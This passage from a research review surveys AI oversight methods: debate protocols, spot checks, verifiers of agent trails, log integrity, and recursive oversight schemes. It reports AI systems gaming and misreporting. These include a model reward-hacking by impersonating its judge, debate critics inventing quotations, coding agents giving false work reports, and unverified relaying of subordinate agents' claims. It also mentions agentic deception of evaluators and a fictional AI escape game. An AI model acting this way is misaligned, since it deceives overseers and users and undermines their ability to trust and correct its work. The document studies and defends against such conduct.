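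Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges mostly didn't know the subject, so what Claude learned in training could act as side knowledge and raise I(Y;M|T). The AI judges had probably learned many of the same facts in their own training and had less to gain. But the debaters had no text to quote from, so judges had to decide which claims to believe without verified evidence. This may help explain why the human judges did so much worse here than in the debates about hidden stories, where they were 84% accurate.

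### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training could make them better at finding evidence, but also better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses a judge model's verdicts as the reward. The usual problem with this method is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task.

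A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge rated the answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, attacking the solution in a short statement. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each solution. If six verdicts favoured the solution, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to train the model.

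In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

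The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who train a model on tasks without known answers can't see when its accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

In debates without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate teaches debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics and found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

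Rebuttals helped more in Kenton and colleagues' tests than in Elasky and colleagues', but only with a very weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then made the verdicts more reliable and the model more accurate. But with this judge, critics often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and solvers replied with capital letters and accusations.

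These experiments mostly concern a gap in skill, since the judge saw the problem and the full written solution. For cases where the judge can't see the text, Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both cite Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who trained models to debate copies of themselves about the QuALITY stories and found that judges became more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the correct answers available. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. One trained to convince a fixed judge of the truth improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too random to learn from. A judge that doesn't act on correct objections may therefore limit what debate can achieve, even when the critic knows the answer.

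## Spot checks of the original record

A judge who can open the original record is no longer limited by the early review's output, and may benefit from reading only a small part of the record. If two debaters have read the whole record and one of them is honest, the amount the judge must read grows very slowly with the record's length.

### A question that depends on every entry

Suppose a record has 1,024 independent entries, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and we want to know whether the number of yeses is odd. A summary that correctly lists 1,023 of the entries gives zero bits of information about the answer, because the missing entry is as likely to make the total odd as even. The full record gives the one bit needed to answer the question, so the summary loses all of that information by omitting less than a thousandth of the entries. A judge working alone would have to read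 all 1,024 entries to find the answer.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have read the record. Alice argues that the total is even and Bob that it is odd. Alice goes through the entries in order and writes down at each step whether the count of yeses so far is odd or even. This takes 1,023 steps. The first step combines the first two entries, and each later step combines the previous result with the next entry. If every step is right, the final result is right. So if the total is odd and Alice's last step gives "even", at least one of her steps is false, and Bob names a false one.

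Bob might name step 611. The judge reads Alice's previous result, "odd", then entry 612 in the record, "no", and then Alice's new result, "even". A "no" can't turn an odd count into an even one, so Bob wins. The judge has read 13 bits in total, 3 for these values and 10 for Bob's message, which has 1,024 possible values (one for each step and one for "no error").

If the total is even, Alice can write 1,023 true steps, so any step Bob names will pass the check and the judge will decide for Alice. The 3 bits verify only one step. The judge trusts the other 1,022 because Bob had a strong incentive to find a false one and didn't. Without Bob, a judge could use 12 bits to check four steps at random, but if exactly one step were false, this would find it about 0.4% of the time.

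### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much a judge has to read in general. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes/no question as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right answer, provided one debater is honest and argues as well as possible. The bits can come from the record or from the debaters' statements, and the judge can choose each one based on those already read. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write. Alice's 1,023 steps add almost nothing to the count because the judge reads very few of them.

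The method in the example is called *cross-examination*. It works for any question whose answer follows from the record by a fixed rule. The rule has to be written as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice states the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, its stated output and its two inputs, so

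debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge must read.

This is close to the least possible for a question that depends on every entry. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, could look in one place first, either of two places second, any of four third, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 places in all, one short of the 1,024 entries. At least one entry could never affect the verdict, so the judge needs at least 11 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that choosing places at random saves at most a few bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

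A judge can settle some questions without a written calculation. Suppose a log covers 32 sessions of 32 actions each, and the question is whether the agent ran the tests at least once in every session. The debater who says no names a session that they claim had no test run, which takes 5 bits. The opponent names an action in that session that they claim was a test run, which takes another 5. The judge then checks whether that action was a test run, which takes 1 more bit, and decides after reading 11 bits in total.

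The main theorem is that, for a record of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every question that an efficient debate can decide. A debate is efficient if its length and the judge's work both grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Irving and colleagues had shown that such debates can decide any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take an impractically long time.

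Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by applying cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step that a judge who had read the whole debate would take, and Bob names a false one. If that reasoning takes a million steps, the real judge reads about 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a record of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is too low for some problems, because the theorem allows log n to be multiplied by a constant. If judging took n³ steps, the method would need about 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the record.

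### What the 13 bits depend on

The judge's 13 bits are enough only if the record survives unaltered and the judge can read any part of it. If Alice could change entry 612 after Bob named her step, the check would be useless. She must also be unable to change her steps after Bob replies.

The question must also have a fixed rule for deciding its answer, as "Is the number of yeses odd?" does. There is no such rule for "Did the agent tamper with the tests?" A debater can direct the engineer to the line where the agent deleted a check, since 18 bits are enough to name any position in a 200,000-token log. But the engineer then has to decide whether the deletion was tampering or sensible maintenance, which may require reading much more. The method is better suited to a narrower question, such as whether the agent edited a file that the user had told it not to touch, because the engineer might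 need to read only the instruction and the edit.

The honest debater must also be able to find the error. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, but recursive oversight schemes must work with debaters whose computing power is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

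In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They ask what a judge can verify with a single untrusted model. No method works for every question, because some answers depend on every entry, and the judge would have to check every one. But if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the entries are wrong, random spot checks can be enough.

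For example, suppose 700 of the 1,024 entries are "no". To claim that most are "yes", a model has to misreport at least 189 of them. If it must submit its full list before the judge picks any entries to check, 15 random checks will expose it about 95% of the time. But to change whether the number of "yes" entries is odd, it needs to misreport only one entry, and 15 random checks would find that entry about 1.5% of the time.

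Many questions about misconduct are more like the odd-or-even question. A single command in a long log may be the only sign that an agent copied customer data, and random checks, like the random audits of cleared cases, will usually miss it. An opponent who knows where to look is much more useful here. Chen and colleagues suggest making an answer less fragile by adding redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. This helps when human judgments are unreliable, but it doesn't add evidence when the agent's action left only one trace.

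### When a few questions made judges worse

The debates between copies of Llama 3.3 70B about three invented worlds had a further part, in which the judge could check some of the debaters' claims. For each check, the judge asked another copy of the model, which had the descriptions of the worlds, whether the text supported the claim. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the judge chose the dishonest side.

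| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without questions and wrong with them, and found two main causes of the new mistakes. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes followed a misleading answer. The judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the answer was "no". In one case, it asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text indicated that the party had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but the judge was told "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

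About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came instead from asking about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, receiving a "yes", and concluding that this debater's whole case was stronger.

The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence, because it comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other figures. If the judge's true error rate were still 5.3%, the judge would have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 39 independent debates. At 1.9%, the rate with no questions, the chance would be nearly 50%. So the result doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

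These judges had to work out for themselves how reliable each answer was and how much it mattered, so more answers could hurt them, though they can't hurt an ideal judge. The judges also chose what to check, often badly, and had no rule connecting a confirmed fact to the verdict, whereas in cross-examination the opponent chooses what to check and a fixed rule determines what the result means. They received another model's one-word answer instead of the passage itself. Showing the judge the passage about the penalty would probably have prevented that mistake.

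### The agent's account and the trail it left

Developers who supervise coding agents often start with the agent's report on its own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

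In one session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and stated that the tables would now exist when needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command that came after a comment, and all of them did. A reviewer who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to doubt it.

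A false report can also pass up through several layers. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can relay subordinate agents' claims to users without verifying them.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's trail. The model is given a list of common kinds of false claim, such as citing a test that checked something else. On 419 reports, the detector's macro-F1 was 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with the same trail and a simple request to find unfaithful claims. Knowing what to look for therefore helped even when the whole trail was available. But the list and the test reports came from the same collection of sessions, so the detector might do worse on other agents' work.

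Access to the trail can also improve training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that an agent rewarded only for apparent results can gain by deceiving its evaluator. In their method, a monitor reads the full trail and tries to expose deception, and a verifier checks the monitor's claim against the trail. The monitor receives a reward of c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. A correct report thus scores at least c more than a wrong one, and it still scores higher on average if the verifier's average error on any report is below c/2. If the agent's penalty for exposed deception is also large enough, honesty is its best strategy. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about stronger agents.

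### A verifier that searches for evidence

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called Sauron that checks an agent's work by reading selected parts of its event trail and of the files and data it left behind. In their example, a user asks a personal assistant agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies only that it has done so, but its trail contains 51 events. One of the 30 criteria for judging the work is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data.

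An investigating model first looks up the total in the saved report, $1,147. It then searches the trail for the account data the agent retrieved, which gives $1,832.48. It submits both figures as claims and cites where it found them. A separate checker confirms each figure at the cited location. For claims that need interpretation, the checker is a language model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. The verdict is that the agent failed this criterion, and it lists evidence that a later reviewer can trace back to the source.

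The researchers tested Sauron on 100 tasks, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a verifier finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96. Gandalf, an existing verifier that inspects the files and data but not the trail, scored 0.92. Autorubric, which reads only the agent's reply, scored 0.65.

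A harder test used 637 pairs, each made up of a sound piece of work and a version of it with a planted fault. Many of the faults were visible only in the trail.

| Verifier | What it could read | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's reply | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Reply and full trail | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Reply, files and data | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Reply, files, data and full trail | 74% | 7% |
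| Sauron | Selected parts of all of these | 97% | 2% |

Without the trail, Autorubric and Gandalf could hardly tell faulty work from sound work, and Autorubric flagged the sound work more often. The full trail helped both a lot, but they still missed many contradictions between what the agent had done and what the files showed.

In a smaller test, taking away Sauron's access to the trail lowered its F1 by 0.15. Giving it the whole trail instead of letting it search raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. Searching therefore lost almost nothing on these tasks, but the tasks were short. The typical trail in the main test had 53 events, far fewer than an agent might leave after working overnight.

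Selective reading saves less when a reviewer must determine whether a trail contains any error of a certain kind, because ruling one out may require reading the whole trail. On 148 trails with real errors, and with no opponent to point out which line to read, Sauron cost about twice as much as verifiers that read each trail in one or two passes. It found more of the errors than they did, but still only 73% of those in general research tasks and 43% of those in coding tasks.

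The researchers also examined all 65 criteria in the main test on which Sauron disagreed with the human judgments. In all but three, the disagreement was about how to interpret the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Sauron was stricter than the people in 48 cases. A clearer rule for interpreting the criteria might settle the disagreements over interpretation, but a better search of the trail wouldn't.

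### Finding the decisions worth checking

Sauron starts with a list of criteria, but an overseer often doesn't know which of an agent's decisions to question. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can find those decisions. In one part of the benchmark, the researchers made five changes to each of 100 programs so that they no longer did what their documentation described. For example, a program that should have counted only exact matches as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning. The programs still passed their existing tests, so the monitor had to compare the code with the documentation.

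Another part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor gets the trail up to the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it. Of the eight models tested, the best two cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 55 sessions. Averaged over three of the models, the success rate fell from 67% for the shortest third of the trails to 42% for the longest third. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, since an agent can make several questionable decisions and the benchmark includes only one objection per session.

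Sun and colleagues also developed a method for organising the evidence before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software groups each user request with the agent's actions and responses, and records where they appear in the original trail. No language model summarises anything at this stage. This method raised the best result from 55 sessions to 61, and the average on the longest trails by 11 points.

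Finding the right passage didn't always lead to understanding it. On the altered programs, the organised evidence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

The researchers added their review method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, checks of an online service had passed because the program reused a stored response, so nobody had tested the live connection. Codex told the user that the connection was unverified only when it had the added review. The other four cases ended similarly, but five chosen examples can't show how often the review would help.

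### What has to be kept

If a storage failure destroys one of the 1,024 entries, no debate can prove to the judge whether the number of yeses was odd. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in real records. They examined 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and could not establish what was wrong with 56 of them because the surviving records were too incomplete.

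Developers can protect an agent's log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that the agent never logged, so Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

Zhao constructs an example in which a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March and specifies what counts as approval. Three separate systems hold the evidence: the agent's log, a server that records approvals, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email passes through. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway shows that the email went out, but the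 server has no record of approval. If the server's records are complete, this one email disproves the claim. For another email, the company lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its data, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

Reviewers can disprove such a claim with one exception, but to confirm it they need evidence about every email sent. They need the gateway's record to know how many emails there were. They also need the version of the policy that applied at the time, because the rules may have changed since.

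*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents' logs include inputs, the tools used and their settings, outputs, results and reasoning traces. Sauron's results suggest also keeping the files and data as the agent left them, because some faults show up only when a reviewer compares those files and data with the log. If a first reviewer's summary cites the original entries, later reviewers can find the passages behind each statement.

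*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, or that at least reveals tampering. It also advises logging selectively, because logs can contain sensitive personal data. Selective logging makes oversight harder, since whoever decides what to leave out has to guess what later reviewers will ask. Restricting who can open the log protects privacy without losing the evidence.

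Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could keep extensive logs and still lack the entry a reviewer needs.

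## Recursive oversight schemes

An agent's log doesn't show everything the agent knew. Suppose the coding agent replaces a slow test with a faster one, and knows from its training that the faster one never fails. The 200,000-token log records the replacement but not the knowledge, so an engineer could read every line and still approve the change. Paul Christiano, who also worked on the 2018 proposals for debate and amplification, called this the *informed oversight* problem. To judge an output reliably, an overseer has to learn what the system knew when it produced that output. One of Christiano's examples is an AI agent meant to paint original pictures. The overseer can check which pictures the agent looked up, but has much more trouble telling whether the agent copied one it had memorised.

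*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two conditions that would together rule out misalignment: the overseer knows everything the AI system knew when it produced an output, and the overseer always endorses outputs correctly. Harm that the system didn't foresee could still occur. The first condition requires more than access to the record X, because the overseer also needs the agent's side knowledge.

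An overseer less capable than the system needs help to meet either condition. Recursive schemes get this help from other AI systems, by dividing the judgment into parts or by building up overseers in stages.

### Amplification, reward modelling and recursive debate

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions, giving each one to a copy of an AI model, and combining the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions. Developers hope that a person with many copies of the current model will always know at least as much as the next model, because the next model learns from their answers.

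Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to evaluation. The 2018 paper that proposed it gives the example of an agent that writes a novel. Reading the whole book to rate it would take the user too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user rates the novel with their help, and this rating is used to train the writing agent. The user trains the helpers the same way, on tasks that are easier to evaluate.

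In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the judge can settle a subclaim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

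### Where the parts lose information

A reviewer working on one part of a case may lack the context to answer well. When two monitors each read half of the coding agent's log, the one that sees the edit to a test file doesn't know that the user had forbidden it. That monitor could correctly answer a narrower question about the file, but the overseer can ask that question only if it knows about the user's instruction.

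The answers can also be too short. The monitor that reads the instruction might report that "the user described the task and set some rules", which is accurate but omits the rule that matters.

A fact may also be visible only when the parts are examined together. Every answer about an individual part can then be correct and still contain no information about that fact, as with the two exact reports of 50% about the connectors.

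Amplification can recover some of what was lost, because the person can ask follow-up questions of copies of the model that still have the log. But the person will ask the right question only if something in the first answers prompts it.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books recursively. It summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could judge most steps without reading the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of the books. Current models would do far better, but a better model wouldn't fix one weakness of the scheme. When the model summarised a section, it could see summaries of what came earlier but nothing of what came later. A remark in chapter 2 may identify the murderer only in light of chapter 30, so even an excellent summariser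 might reasonably leave it out.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Recursive debate is also vulnerable to what researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater makes a long argument containing an error that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

In the standard example, Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 92.9. Alice therefore makes two subclaims, that no number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633 and that no number from 47 to 92 does. Bob works out that 8,633 is 89 × 97, so he disputes the second subclaim and wins.

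Suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that one of Alice's subclaims is false. Working out which one would be a step towards factoring the number, which is as impractical as breaking an RSA key. If Bob picks a half at random each round, his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and there could be a thousand rounds.

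Cross-examination worked in the odd-or-even example because Bob could check each of Alice's steps with little effort. Here he can't, although he knows she is lying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose naturally in experiments by Barnes in 2020, in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest side could often build an argument whose error was very hard to locate. A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either, for the same reason as in the odd-or-even example.

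In one solution, from 2024, the debater writes out the whole argument in a form people can judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But for a large program, the debater must document how and why every part works, which gives up the main saving of recursion.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, states her subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the one his next set of probabilities implies. In the final round, it depends on how far his probability was from the person's verdict. She gains only if she named the right direction.

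Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so the main claim is certainly false even though each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She can never show that he made a large mistake, so she earns very little.

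The same answer from Bob would cause trouble for an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob is completely wrong about the main claim, but his probability for each subclaim is still off by only 10 points. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ-stable* if the following holds at every step:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

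whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 10% chances can add up to certainty. If the conclusion is the majority view of many subclaims and two thirds of them are true, ρ is about 4, so the argument tolerates small errors much better.

A prover whose only workable arguments are unstable will lose on average, even if the claim is true. This is the better way for oversight to fail, because the estimator can still beat dishonest provers whose arguments are unstable.

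The theorem has practical limits. Bob's computation grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to be adapted to Alice's. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

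### Random checks based on sensitivity

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice claims that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice asserts that 66 of them support it. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance of hitting a false one. For a large number of papers this approaches

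(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice had asserted that 50 papers support the assumption, one false assertion would reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. He could then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she would lose immediately.

Li and colleagues show that the general measure, *fractional block sensitivity*, is equivalent to the ρ of the earlier protocol. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If Bob picks subclaims at random in proportion to these weights, he will pick a false one at least 1/ρ of the time whenever the conclusion is false.

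For example, Alice might claim that the agent disobeyed the user. She asserts that the user forbade edits to a file (A), that an edit appears in the agent's log (B), and that an edit appears in the file's version history (C). Her conclusion requires A and at least one of B and C. The weights are 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, which add up to 2, so Bob checks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If the conclusion is false, either A is false or both B and C are, so he has at least a 50% chance of picking a false assertion. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the assertions, but he doesn't need to know which of them is false.

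Alice then has to defend the chosen subclaim with subclaims of her own, and so on for d levels, until a person judges the last one. If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ, each run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least

1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching the lie. The chance of missing it in all n runs is therefore at most (63/64)^n, which falls to 5% after about 190 runs. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 end points, so about 190 judgments replace nearly a million. This saving depends on keeping the tree shallow, because with ten levels the chance of catching the lie in each run could be as low as one in a million.

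Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

### How close this is to the best possible

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better under their assumptions. Suppose each step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every end point is a different question. If a checker asks a person about m end points, its probability of accepting a true claim can be at most m/ρ^d higher than for some false claim with the same tree of subclaims. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs a difference of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which takes at least 0.9 × 64, or 58 judgments after rounding up, in the example with three levels. The limit holds even if the checker sees the entire tree and has an honest Bob to help.

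The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask them. Some protocols in computer science do far better by using the rule that produces the answers, but nobody can write out the rule behind a person's judgment. Li and colleagues leave open whether a less demanding assumption about human judgment would allow better protocols.

The limit on sensitivity makes misconduct easier to prove than innocence. If an agent copied customer data, Alice can point to one command, and her argument has a sensitivity of 1. If it didn't, the obvious argument is that none of its 10,000 commands copied the data. An error about any one of them would reverse this conclusion, so the sensitivity is 10,000 and Alice would lose under any practical limit. Random checks are therefore most useful when the argument has much more evidence than it needs and no opponent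 can easily find the error.

### Judges who make mistakes

The calculation of 190 runs assumes that the person never misjudges an end point, so a single loss proves Alice wrong. If the person makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 190 runs about 85% of the time. The overseer could count losses instead, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, but telling these rates apart reliably would take several hundred runs.

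*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) finds that mistaken verdicts can do even more damage when developers use debate for training. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard at the start. In each round they receive a new question, one of them proposes an answer, they debate it, and the judge gives a verdict. They never learn the correct answer, so they have to work out the standard from the verdicts.

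For any number d above 1, there are tasks where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes in total if all the judge's verdicts are right, but makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce a model that is wrong much more often.

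Lechner and colleagues also construct tasks where opposed debaters can't learn the standard, but cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that reveal the most about the standard, whereas opposed debaters choose arguments to win.

These worst cases don't show how often training by debate would fail in practice. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate kept the model's accuracy near its peak despite an imperfect judge.

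Lechner and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the theory of debate, which usually assumes that AI systems surpass people by computing more. They think AI systems are more likely to surpass people by having learned facts about the world that people haven't. This would make informed oversight harder. An agent that distrusts a file because it resembles thousands of others seen in training may be right, but its judgment doesn't break down into small steps that a person can check.

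### Critiques of critiques

People might find it easier to judge a review than to write one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several levels of review. A critic receives a question and two people's answers to it, and gives an answer with reasons. A second-level critic receives the same material and two such critiques. Critics at every level see the question and everything written so far, so the earlier outputs don't limit what a later critic can know.

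The researchers gave 32 graduates five multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for majority votes of first-level critiques that together took about as much work as one second-level critique.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
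| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, but much of the second rise came from collecting more opinions. On average, critiques of critiques (the second level) beat votes that took the same effort by 1.6 points, or one question in 64. The researchers also tried a third level in English and mathematics, where it beat same-effort votes of second-level critiques by 4.2 and 2.6 points. Reviewers also tended to become more confident at higher levels, and on the Chinese test the average time per question fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 for a second-level critique.

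In another experiment, the same people reviewed answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models, on questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The people were more accurate than the AI outputs in 10 of 12 comparisons. On an advanced English test, they scored 34.4% alone, 59.4% when they saw two answers from the smaller model, and 67.2% when they also saw two of its critiques. Those critiques were right 61.7% of the time. Adding a third level lowered people's accuracy in three of the four combinations of test and model.

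When AI models did all the reviewing, critiques usually failed to improve on the original answers. On hard questions, if Qwen2.5-14B received one right and one wrong answer, its critique was right 55.5% of the time. If both answers were wrong, its critique was right 1.1% of the time, and the second and third levels of critique were right at most 1.6% of the time. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may be better critics. But an extra level of review adds little if the critics only choose between the answers they receive.

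On the mathematics test, the question contained everything needed to work out the answer, so critiques could add only usable information, and the gains must have come from making the task easier. On the English tests, critiques could also add side knowledge, such as vocabulary the reviewers lacked. Wen and colleagues didn't test reviewers who had the critiques but not the question. For those reviewers, the critiques would limit how much they could recover.

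### Chains of overseers

Another proposal is to have a trusted weak model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

They had language models play four games, each with an overseer's side and an adversary's side. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the correct side. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a harmful feature hidden in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and adversary, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating O beats an adversary with rating A with probability

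1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

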